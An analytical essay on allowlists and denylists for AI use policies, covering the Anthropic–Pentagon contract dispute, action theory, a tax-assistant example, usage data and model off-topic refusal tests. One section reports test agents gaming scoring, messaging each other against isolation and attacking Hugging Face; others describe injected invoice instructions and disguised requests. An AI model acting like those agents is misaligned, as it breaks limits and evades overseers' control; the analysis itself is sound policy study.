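The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department was about uses that Anthropic had explicitly prohibited. It began in autumn 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026), when the department wanted to put Claude on its internal AI platform. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department asked for a clause allowing all lawful uses instead.

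Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as described in a later court opinion. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

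OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. Under its contract, the department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The passage appears in Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog who consulted an expert in national security law.

A policy that permits "all lawful purposes" is in effect a denylist with a single entry, "illegal uses". The developer doesn't have to define anything, and the customer may use the AI for anything the law doesn't forbid.

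### What the law already permits

Astral Codex Ten argues that American law permits much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Roughly, the government may not seek out Americans' communications in bulk, but it may keep those it obtains incidentally. An agency that taps an undersea cable to look for foreign terrorists may store the messages of millions of Americans and later search them for a particular person. The government may also buy data from companies and analyse it in bulk, except for some mobile phone location records.

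These rules are older than the technology. Until recently, no agency could employ enough people to read every message in a large database, which protected privacy even where the law did not. An AI system could read them all and, in Astral Codex Ten's example, give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. No legislature decided to permit such scores; they became practical after the law was written, much as Grok's images became common after the EU had written its list. A developer that leaves unlisted uses to the general law therefore inherits its gaps, which legislators may be slower to fill than the developer would be.

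For autonomous weapons, the main restriction is a departmental directive rather than a law passed by Congress. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate", and the government calls the term flexible. The department can also rewrite the directive, so the customer would be able to change part of the list that binds it.

OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. One clause cites the directive by date. Astral Codex Ten doubts that the dated citation would override the general permission for all lawful purposes, and thinks courts would normally read "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of use. The post's legal argument seems sound to me, but only for the published wording, since most of the contract is secret.

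OpenAI also relies on measures outside the contract's wording, including its own technical safeguards, its staff's involvement and a rule that its models run only in the cloud. It says the cloud rule excludes fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. Astral Codex Ten objects that a cloud-based AI could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots already do.

### Where the two prohibitions end

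Anthropic's two prohibitions are more protective than "all lawful purposes", but their scope is open to dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" only for mass searches of its databases, and calls building those databases "gathering". In ordinary usage, both are surveillance. The two sides could therefore sign a contract banning mass surveillance and still disagree about whether Claude may sort a purchased database of phone records.

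"Fully autonomous" is no easier to define. Some weapons need a person to approve each shot, others let a person supervise and intervene, and a few act alone. Astral Codex Ten considers full autonomy clearly appropriate for some naval systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A prohibition on only "fully" autonomous weapons also would not cover a system in which a tired operator approves a target every few seconds. Anthropic could add more detail, but each new term would need a definition too. Users can deliberately exploit gaps in a prohibition, for example by dividing a prohibited task into steps that each look permitted.

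Someone must decide what the words in a prohibition mean. If the developer decides, the customer cannot be sure what it has bought, and if the customer decides, the prohibition may restrict very little.

### The Pentagon's case and the courts

The Pentagon's main argument is about operational certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration's position, objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that military authority belongs to the president and the department rather than to a technology company, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. A commander who relied on several suppliers might also have to remember several different lists.

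This argument is stronger than it first appears, because Claude might mistakenly refuse a permitted request in the middle of an operation. But OpenAI's models might do the same if OpenAI keeps control of its safeguards. Replacing two prohibitions with "all lawful purposes" changes the contract but doesn't by itself make the model more predictable. The Pentagon could also have avoided the uncertainty by buying from another company, without declaring Anthropic a risk.

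Hegseth had made that declaration under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one designation as "illegal and baseless". Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. Lin based the decision partly on the fact that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat.

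On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted the operational argument, citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No later ruling had emerged by early December. The litigation is about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, so even a final judgment may not settle what counts as mass surveillance.

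### The case for permitting by default

A denylist permits anything it doesn't list, which leaves these gaps but also lets people find new uses without asking anyone. An archivist who discovers that a chatbot can read eighteenth-century handwriting can start work the same afternoon. Under an allowlist, the archivist would have to wait for someone to add "reading old handwriting", and might well give up.

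The nudifier ban shows how many legitimate uses a list's author can overlook. Although the ban covers one narrow subject, its drafters had to make exceptions for virtual clothes fitting, mammograms, anatomical simulations, emergency treatment of patients who cannot consent, police investigations and safety testing. They also excluded edits that only brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background. Forgetting mammograms would have affected one area of medicine, whereas anyone writing an allowlist for all image software would have to think of every legitimate kind of picture.

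How long each list takes to correct matters as well. The earlier threshold for refusing unlisted uses, q > B / (B + H), ignored time. Let B and H now be the benefit of a harmless use and the damage of a harmful one per day. Suppose it takes T days to add a harmful use to the denylist and S days to add a harmless use to the allowlist. A new use then costs qHT on average under the denylist, in damage before the ban, and (1 − q)BS under the allowlist, in benefits lost before approval. Refusing by default is better when

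q > BS / (BS + HT).

If both lists take equally long to correct, the delays cancel and the threshold is still about 2% with B = 1 and H = 50. If a harmful use takes 338 days to ban, as in the EU, but a harmless one takes a week to approve, the threshold falls to about 0.04%, or one use in 2,400. If a developer can block a harmful use in 16 days, the time X took to restrict Grok, but approvals take 338 days, the threshold rises to about 30%.

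So permitting by default suits a developer that watches its users and reacts quickly much better than it suits a legislature. But the values of B and H are invented, and X's restriction let some of the banned use through. The formula also assumes that damage builds up steadily and stops when the ban takes effect. It would be badly misleading for a use that could kill thousands of people on the first day, and even a deepfake can keep circulating after the tool that made it is gone.

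Another argument for denylists is that people can read the prohibitions beforehand and know what will get them into trouble, and whoever writes the list has to justify each entry. The European Union acknowledged that the nudifier ban interferes with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but defended it partly on the grounds that the text is closely tailored and clarifies what providers must do. It is reasonable to expect a government to justify each restriction on what people may write or draw. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to justify every permission instead, but they were protecting files on a shared computer.

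However, the notice a denylist gives is only as clear as its entries. A company that makes an image generator knows it needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, but until the Commission finishes its guidelines, it must guess whether its own qualify.

### Do catch-all clauses close the gaps?

The obvious way to fix this is to end the list with a catch-all such as "and other harmful uses". OpenAI's right to withhold access for unlisted uses works similarly. The list's writer then doesn't have to foresee every harmful use, and a user can't justify making a nudifier by pointing out that the list doesn't mention it.

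A catch-all clause added to a denylist also prohibits any unlisted use that the person applying it judges to be harmful. If that person would have refused everything on the list anyway, the list serves only as a set of examples, and their judgment determines what is refused.

Refusing some unlisted uses can still be worthwhile when most of the refusals are mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unlisted uses are harmful, again with B = 1 and H = 50. Permitting them all produces a net loss of 20. If a reviewer stops 18 of the harmful uses but also mistakenly stops 49 of the 980 harmless ones, there is a net gain of 831, even though nearly three-quarters of the refusals are wrong. That gain does little for the people behind the 49 harmless uses, who could not have told from the list that they would be refused.

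The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is willing to act and does so before the damage is done. A catch-all in Article 5 would have let the Commission move against nudifiers in January 2026 without waiting for an amendment. But the Commission probably would not have done so, because Virkkunen thought existing laws were sufficient. An explicit entry makes it harder for an official to decide that a harm is someone else's responsibility.

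In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to two named prohibitions because they left the company some control over lawful operations. A catch-all ban on "other harmful uses" would have made the dispute worse, because it would have left Anthropic far more control and the Pentagon could not have known in advance what the ban covered.

The "supply chain risk" designation that the government used in that dispute has the same defect. The phrase is broad, and a supplier could not tell from it that refusing a contract term might qualify. According to Astral Codex Ten, no American company had ever received the designation before. The trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens the range of activities that count as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic argues in its request for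 a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The safeguards test in the nudifier ban is a more promising use of judgement. "Reasonable and adequate" is vague, but it applies to one named harm, so a company knows what it has to prevent, if not exactly how much prevention is enough. "Other harmful uses" specifies neither. The severity of the penalty also matters. If a developer blocks an unlisted use, explains why and hears an appeal, an innocent customer loses a few days. A €35 million fine for an unlisted use would be much harder to defend.

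## How far does an allowlist fail when tasks have no clear edges?

An allowlist for image software could have kept nudifiers out even if whoever wrote it had never heard of them. But an allowlist works only if someone can tell whether a request is for a listed task, and many tasks have no clear edges. Human actions raise a similar problem. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how many things a person has done when what they did fits several descriptions.

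### One act or four?

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump that supplies a house with poisoned water. She argues that moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the household are, in these circumstances, a single act. An act can have many true descriptions, and the person doing it may know only some of them.

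The philosopher Donald Davidson took the same view in a 1963 article, which Pfeifer (1989) quotes in *Actions and Other Events*. Davidson's example is someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson says this person has done one thing, which can be described in four ways.

Alvin Goldman replied in a 1970 book that these are distinct acts. For Goldman, two acts are the same only if they involve the same agent, property and time, and flipping a switch is a different property from turning on a light. One argument relies on the word "by". People turn on a light by flipping a switch. If the two were one act, it should also be true that they flip a switch by turning on a light, but it isn't. In *Action and Crime*, Goldman also describes Ned, whose piano playing puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. It seems false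 that putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly, so putting Dolly to sleep cannot be the same act as playing the piano.

Goldman's view implies that people perform a great many acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out that, on this view, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling would be engaged in three different pumpings. Goldman answers a similar complaint about a kiss by saying that John kissed Mary once, because only one of his acts is an instance of exactly "kissing Mary". Kissing her tenderly is an instance of another type.

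Whoever is right, the author of a list still has to choose descriptions. Suppose an allowlist contains the entry "operate the pump". Let T(x) be the set of true descriptions of an act x, and let A be the set of descriptions on the allowlist. One possible rule permits x if at least one of its descriptions is on the list:

T(x) ∩ A ≠ ∅.

Under this rule the man may poison the household, because he does it by operating the pump. A stricter rule permits x only if all its descriptions are on the list:

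T(x) ⊆ A.

This rule stops the poisoner and everyone else, because every act has true descriptions that nobody would think to list, such as "frightening a squirrel" or "pumping on a Tuesday". Whoever writes the list therefore has to say which descriptions matter. On Goldman's view, operating the pump and poisoning the household are separate acts, and only the first is listed, but the man cannot do the first without the second. The list's writer then has to say which of these acts matter, which is the same decision.

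A denylist is easier to apply than an allowlist, at least in theory, because one bad description is enough to refuse an act, no matter how many good descriptions it also has. If "poison people" is on the denylist, the man pumping poisoned water breaks the rule however innocently he describes what he is doing. In practice, enforcing the rule still requires knowing that the water is poisoned.

Criminal law is a long list of this kind. Pfeifer quotes the philosopher Monroe Beardsley on a New Jersey case in which a woman shot her boyfriend. The court gave her ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and seven more for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley wondered how the last two could be separate crimes unless they were separate acts. The woman faced two possession charges because the legislature had written two entries, though Goldman may be right that a fine-grained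 theory of action helps to explain what an offence is.

### Choosing the grain for a tax assistant

Suppose a firm offers an assistant for people filling in their tax returns. The assistant receives six requests, and the firm wants it to answer the first four. The table shows what happens under three allowlists, each with a single entry.

| Request | Wanted? | "Explain tax forms" | "Help with a tax return" | "Help with personal finance" |
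|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a box on a form | Yes | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Translate a note on the form | Yes | Refused | Permitted | Permitted |
| Write a formula to total receipts | Yes | Refused | Permitted | Permitted |
| Draft an appeal against a penalty | Yes | Refused | Permitted | Permitted |
| Advise on forming a company | No | Refused | Refused | Permitted |
| Estimate an affordable mortgage | No | Refused | Refused | Permitted |
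| **Wrong refusals** | | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wrong permissions** | | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each entry covers everything that the narrower one before it covers, so broadening an entry can't increase wrong refusals or reduce wrong permissions. If the firm had to choose between the narrowest entry and the broadest, it would compare the three benefits lost under the narrowest with the two harms allowed under the broadest. If B is the benefit of a wanted answer and H is the damage from an unwanted one, the narrowest entry is better when 2H > 3B, or H > 1.5B. Bad mortgage advice could easily do more than one and a half times as much damage as a translated note does good.

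The middle entry is error-free only under a convenient reading. If the penalty concerns a return that the customer filed two years ago, a strict reader could say that appealing against it is no longer help with a return, which would be one wrong refusal. A lenient reader could allow help with forming a company because it changes what the customer must declare next year, which would be one wrong permission. The two readers disagree about a third of the requests, although both apply the same five words.

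The firm could avoid the argument by listing the four wanted requests separately. This also produces no mistakes until a customer asks the assistant to check a total against a bank statement, a request the firm would surely want answered but didn't list. Adding detail makes the list grow quickly. If tax requests differed in just ten yes-or-no respects (such as whether the return is for this year and whether it is for a business), there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of request. Most of those differences wouldn't matter to the firm, but someone would have to decide which ones did.

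### Abilities that come with a permitted task

Even when everyone agrees on what an allowlist entry covers, the assistant needs general abilities to carry out the task. A model that can write a formula to total receipts can also write one that ranks football teams or works out a gambler's odds. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that a general-purpose language model, by learning to fill in missing words in large amounts of text, builds an internal representation that serves many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Further training can improve its performance at one task, but the model still relies on that representation.

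The firm therefore can't buy a model that has only the abilities on its list. It has to check each request, and customers can disguise requests. For example, a customer could probably get a league table by putting football scores in a column headed "receipts".

Most leaks of this kind are harmless. The firm pays for a little computing, and the customer gets something that any open chatbot would have supplied. They are more serious when a permitted task needs an ability that is dangerous elsewhere. An assistant that looks for security flaws in its owner's software can also look for them in other people's. A deployer deciding how much checking an entry needs should therefore consider the worst use of the ability behind it, as well as how often customers stray from the subject.

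### Permitted steps, unlisted wholes

Suppose the tax assistant refuses to estimate an affordable mortgage. The customer asks what "net income" means on the form, then asks for a formula to total a year's net income. The customer goes on to ask, one at a time, for formulas to total receipts for regular expenses, subtract those expenses from the income, and divide the result by twelve. Each request looks like help with a tax return, but together the answers tell the customer roughly how much money is left each month to repay a loan, which is most of the estimate the assistant refused to give.

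Reviewing the combinations in advance is hopeless. With 20 permitted tasks, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible sequences of five.

People can split up prohibited tasks too, but whoever enforces a denylist knows which tasks to look for across a conversation. An allowlist doesn't identify the harmful tasks, and most of the tasks it leaves out are innocent. Customers who ask about net income may be settling a dead parent's affairs, preparing for a divorce or checking an accountant's work, none of which is on the firm's list. If the assistant refused every series of requests that added up to an unlisted task, it would turn away many of the people it was built for.

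Listing only the smallest steps doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an argument by Michael Thompson that there may be no smallest steps. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone from one place to another also intentionally pushes it halfway there, and halfway to the halfway point, and so on without end. Many philosophers think the division stops at basic actions, such as simple movements of the body. But an allowlist of basic actions would still be nearly useless, because the poisoner's basic action, moving his arm up and down, is harmless in almost any other setting.

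### Identical requests with different purposes

Anscombe's account suggests a better way to choose among descriptions. The man moves his arm to operate the pump, operates the pump to refill the water supply, and refills the water supply to poison the household. The last description gives his purpose. An allowlist of purposes would block the poisoner but permit a man who only wanted to fill the tank.

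A request may not reveal its purpose. Suppose two people ask the tax assistant to total their receipts by month, one to complete a return and the other to pad an expense claim. If the requests are identical and the assistant knows nothing else about the two people, it cannot permit one and refuse the other except by luck. If 90 out of 100 such requests have a purpose on the allowlist, permitting them all wrongly permits 10, while refusing them all wrongly refuses 90. More generally, if a share p of identical requests has a listed purpose, any policy that treats them alike gets at least the smaller of p and 1 − p wrong.

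More information can reduce that minimum, but rewording the list cannot. Accounting software that already holds a client's records can identify much more reliably what the receipts are for. Asking the customer helps less, because once people learn that the assistant accepts any request made "for my tax return", they will add those words to unrelated requests.

Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job of pumping. She asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are. Anyone who writes a list that relies on declared purposes assumes that they can.

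Sometimes the description of an act that matters becomes true only after the act. Pfeifer discusses a case in which Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. Goldman argues from this gap that the shooting and the killing are different acts, and Davidson's defenders reply that they are one act. On either view, nobody could truthfully have said at one o'clock that Donald had killed Alvin. Similarly, a letter explaining a business's losses may become part of a fraud only when the customer adds false figures and posts it. The assistant has to decide whether to write the letter before that happens.

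### The entry that readmits everything

If a tax assistant's allowlist includes "Follow the instructions in this document", it permits any task that a person can describe in a document. The entry might seem sensible because tax forms contain many instructions, such as adding two boxes and entering the total in a third. But it also permits the assistant to write a wedding speech if a customer uploads a page asking for one.

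An allowlist entry that lets the system follow the instructions in a document permits every possible use, because someone can write a document asking for any of them. Adding this one entry would undo the limits set by 500 careful ones. Software allowlists have the same problem when they trust an interpreter, a program that runs whatever script it receives.

Adding "as long as the instructions ask only for listed tasks" makes the entry safe but redundant, since the assistant is already allowed to do those tasks. Limiting the documents is more useful. The firm could permit the assistant to follow the instructions on the tax authority's current forms, which someone at the firm has read. That covers a finite set of instructions and is probably what the original entry was meant to allow.

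Entries such as "answer the customer's question", "fix this spreadsheet" and "do what the letter asks" all leave the task to be defined after the list is finished, to varying degrees. An author can find such entries by asking who will decide what the task involves. "Translate this note" doesn't have this fault, because the task is translation whichever note the customer chooses. But with "do what the letter asks", whoever wrote the letter chooses the task, and that person may not be the customer. For example, a dishonest supplier could send an invoice with a line telling the assistant to pay a different bank account.

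### When the task is listed but the means are not

An allowlist entry can name a task precisely without specifying how the system may do it. "Obtain this customer's refund" covers filling in a claim, but also inventing a receipt or guessing the password to a tax account. This matters much more for an agent that can act than for a chatbot that only writes text.

A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the case. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Each test gave an agent a target program and one weakness to exploit. The instructions specified the permitted means as well as the task, making clear that the agent should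 use only that weakness and would fail if it used another approach.

The test's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into through the intended weakness, so the permitted means often could not work. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the scoring system instead. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion deserves some caution, because the investigators relied on other AI agents to read most of the transcripts and found that those agents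 made mistakes.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presents the incident as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue their assigned objectives. An allowlist with the entry "complete this test" would not have ruled out the attack, which was a means to a passing score. Adding the permitted means did not prevent it either, because the agents could read the restriction and disregard it. A denylist entry such as "do not attack other companies" would probably not have stopped them, since they already knew they were breaking the rules. Limits on means need to be built into the network and the tools, where an agent cannot simply decide to ignore them.

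Even those limits depend on what a permitted tool can do. The agents exchanged messages through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Permission to install software also let them leave notes for other agents, just as permission to total receipts also gives an AI the ability to rank football teams.

A separate list of means is manageable for a small system. If the tax assistant has four tasks and five tools, the firm has 20 combinations to consider. It can let the assistant use a calculator for a tax return without letting it send a payment.

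### From a fixed menu to an open assistant

How much these problems weaken an allowlist depends on the system. Wang and colleagues contrast general-purpose AI with task-specific systems, which have a defined purpose and range of inputs. Testers can examine a task-specific system knowing it will operate only within those bounds. But the two kinds are ends of a range, because a deployer can put a general-purpose model inside a very restrictive product.

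One tool near the restrictive end reads a photograph of a receipt and returns one of 12 expense categories. Ordinary software discards any other output, so customers would never see a poem even if the model could write one. A determined customer could still extract other information by hiding instructions in the photographs and using the categories as a code. But each reply can distinguish only 12 possibilities, so each letter of the alphabet would need two replies, and a 1,000-letter message would take 2,000 photographs, which hardly anyone would bother to send.

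Limiting a system to a few possible outputs doesn't prevent every harm. A tool that sorts receipts will sort forged ones as readily as real ones, and a system that can answer only "hire" or "reject" can still discriminate. Wang and colleagues mention hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening as task-specific uses that raise fairness concerns.

The tax assistant falls in the middle. It writes free text, so it has all the problems described above, but its subject has a clear core even though its exact limits are unclear. The list should plainly allow a question about which box to use for bank interest and exclude a request for a wedding speech. It will produce mistakes in borderline cases, but it will fail badly only if the list's author includes an open-ended entry or gives the assistant powerful tools.

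An allowlist of tasks fails almost completely for an open assistant, which is supposed to help with whatever people bring to it. Entries broad enough to cover what people want also cover nearly everything else, and narrow entries would make the assistant refuse most of what people bought it for. Wang and colleagues find a similar problem in laws that regulate general-purpose models directly. The same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and each use has its own risks. A single rule for the model covers all of these uses but must leave out the details that make each one risky.

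| Problem | Fixed menu | Single-subject assistant | Open assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries too broad or too narrow | Rare | Near the edges of the subject | Nearly everywhere |
| General abilities | Blocked by the menu | Available through disguised requests | Available on request |
| Steps that add up to an unlisted whole | Possible but very slow | Easy | Easy |
| Hidden purposes | Remain | Remain | Remain |
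| Open-ended entries | None | Avoidable | Almost unavoidable |
| Unlisted means | None without tools | Depend on the tools | Depend on the tools |

### Can examples replace exact definitions?

People can usually manage without exact definitions. A new clerk at a tax office learns which questions to answer by watching colleagues, without anyone defining "tax question". An allowlist could likewise give examples of permitted and refused requests, and leave a person or a model to judge which examples each new request most resembles.

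Two judges both know that the firm wants its tax assistant to help with the first four of the six requests but not the last two. A customer now asks whether to claim a flat rate or the actual costs of running a car. One judge thinks the firm wants the assistant to help with anything that goes on a return, and answers the question. The other thinks the firm wants it to help with paperwork but not advise on financial decisions, and refuses. Both principles fit all six examples, so the judges have to decide which similarities to the old requests matter. That means choosing among descriptions of the new request, as the author of the list had to do.

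More examples would narrow the possibilities, but a stated reason may narrow them faster. If the list's author explains that the firm's insurance covers only work on tax returns, the car question is easy to answer, and so are many others the author never considered.

Judgement also works less well when the list requires more of it. Suppose two judges always agree on clear requests, and each independently gives the answer the firm wants for 80% of borderline ones. They agree on a borderline request with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 40 of every 1,000 requests to a tax assistant are borderline, the judges disagree on about 13 of them, and each makes eight mistakes. If 500 of every 1,000 requests to an open assistant are borderline, they disagree on 160, and each makes 100 mistakes. These figures are invented, and only measurement can show how many requests to a real assistant are borderline.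 But examples and judgement work much better for an assistant with one subject than for an open one.

A judge who sees the whole conversation may also notice when permitted steps are adding up to a mortgage estimate. But a judge who sees only the wording of two identical requests can't tell that their purposes differ, and so can do no better than the list. Customers can also try to sway a judge, for example by claiming to be an accountant to get an answer that was refused.

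## How well do lists of permitted tasks work in practice?

A firm that gives its assistant an allowlist needs the list to cover most reasonable requests and the model to decline anything not on it. AI companies' data on chatbot use give a rough idea of how much a list could cover. Several research groups have tested whether models keep to the tasks they are given.

### How much real use could a list cover?

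*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use of ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. An automated system sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample contained 1.5 million conversations, and the researchers did not read the messages. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations.

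An allowlist with those three entries would therefore cover nearly four-fifths of use. It would also permit almost anything, because even a phishing e-mail counts as writing. A finer division of the same data into 24 topics separates tutoring from health advice, but still puts editing a wedding speech in the same category as editing a blackmail letter.

OpenAI also reports that about 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% were "expressing", which includes personal reflection and play. It is hard to think of an allowlist entry other than "chat" that would cover the last group.

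Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of consumer messages to more than 70%, so a list of office tasks would have covered a shrinking share of them. The study leaves out business plans, where an employer might well want an allowlist.

Anthropic sorts conversations much more finely, using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each job. Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 distinct work tasks in its November 2025 data from Claude.ai, its chat service. The most common, fixing errors in software, accounted for 6% of use. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), in one week of February the ten most common tasks made up 33% of use through the API and 19% of use on Claude.ai, where their share had been 24% three months earlier.

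Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) adds a classification of conversations by what Claude produces, with more than 30 categories. The three most common are explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

| Data | Entries on the list | Share of use covered |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to July 2025 | 3 broad topics | Nearly 80% |
| Claude, spring 2026 | 3 types of output | 43% |
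| Claude.ai, February 2026 | 10 job tasks | 19% |
| Claude API, February 2026 | 10 job tasks | 33% |

The products and their users differ, but most of the gap between 80% and 19% probably comes from how broad or narrow the categories are. The API figure is more encouraging for allowlists. It combines traffic from many businesses, and a single business's product is likely to repeat the same few tasks much more often than the combined traffic does.

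A catalogue of job tasks is a poor fit for a chatbot that people also use outside work. In February, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal. Anthropic still matches questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance to occupations, and a rise in such questions slightly lowered its estimate of the average wage for the work Claude does. The catalogue also doesn't distinguish good purposes from bad ones, so fixing bugs in a school's timetable software and fixing bugs in a computer virus both count as "modifying software to correct errors".

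Almost every task in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier one. New tasks may still be more common than this suggests, which would be bad news for anyone writing an allowlist. O*NET's tasks are fixed in advance, so the system will tend to file a new use under an old description. For example, an archivist who starts using Claude to read eighteenth-century handwriting might just add to the count for transcribing documents.

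What people ask AI to do also varies with the day of the week and the time of year. Anthropic found that personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A list based on requests made during office hours in May would therefore be a poor guide to what people need at weekends or just before the tax deadline.

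### How long would the list have to be?

The share of the top ten tasks doesn't show how many entries a useful list would need. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose there are 20,000 types of task, and a task's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so that the second most common task is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. A list of the n most common tasks then covers a share

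C(n) = H(n) / H(20,000), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The top 100 tasks cover about half of all requests, the top 1,000 about 71% and the top 2,000 about 78%. Once a list is fairly long, doubling it adds only about 6.6 percentage points, because coverage grows roughly like the logarithm of the list's length.

Under this assumption, the top ten tasks cover 28% of requests, well above the 19% on Claude.ai. If frequency falls slightly more slowly, as 1/rank^0.9, they cover 18%, which is much closer.

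| Entries on the list | Covered if frequency falls as 1/rank | Covered if it falls as 1/rank^0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 18% |
| 100 | 49% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 90% |

Matching the top ten tasks is weak evidence about the rarer ones, and a list's coverage also depends on the total number of task types. If there were only 3,000 types, close to the number Anthropic observed in November, a list of 2,000 would cover about 95% of requests under the 1/rank rule. Nobody can settle the true number by counting, because it depends on how finely tasks are divided.

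A large developer could easily afford to write a list of permitted tasks, so writing it is not the main difficulty. At ten minutes an entry, one person could write 2,000 entries in about eight weeks. If there were 20,000 types of task, covering 95% of requests would take about 11,800 entries, or nearly a year's work.

Even an allowlist with high coverage will annoy many people. If a list covers 78% of requests and someone makes 20 unrelated ones, the chance that the list covers them all is 0.78²⁰, or about 0.7%. With 95% coverage, it is still only 36%. People often repeat requests, so an accountant who asks for the same spreadsheet every Friday might never be refused. But a general chatbot with a 2,000-entry allowlist would eventually refuse a harmless request from most of its regular users.

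### Do models stay on topic when told to?

A deployer with a narrower product can write a much shorter list. Deployers usually impose it through a system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works, using system prompts written for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers, one for human resources questions and one for medical appointments. Each prompt stated the assistant's role and described, with examples, what it could do and what it had to refuse, including any question outside its subject.

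In each of three languages, every assistant received 50 permitted questions and 3,351 factual exam questions on other subjects. The exam questions appeared first in their plain form and then disguised to look relevant. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones. The table gives the error rates in English for seven of these models.

| Model | Permitted questions refused | Plain off-topic questions accepted | Disguised off-topic questions accepted |
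|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to their instructions at least 95% of the time, even when the questions were disguised. Llama-3.3 accepted nearly every disguised question. Oddly, Claude 3.5 Haiku did much worse on plain questions than on disguised ones, so passing one test doesn't guarantee that a model will pass an easier one.

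Letting a model reason before it answered had unpredictable effects. One Qwen-3 model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), refused 97% of plain off-topic questions without reasoning but only 38% with it. Another, with 30 billion, refused 82% without reasoning and nearly 100% with it. A deployer who switches to a slightly different model therefore needs to rerun the tests.

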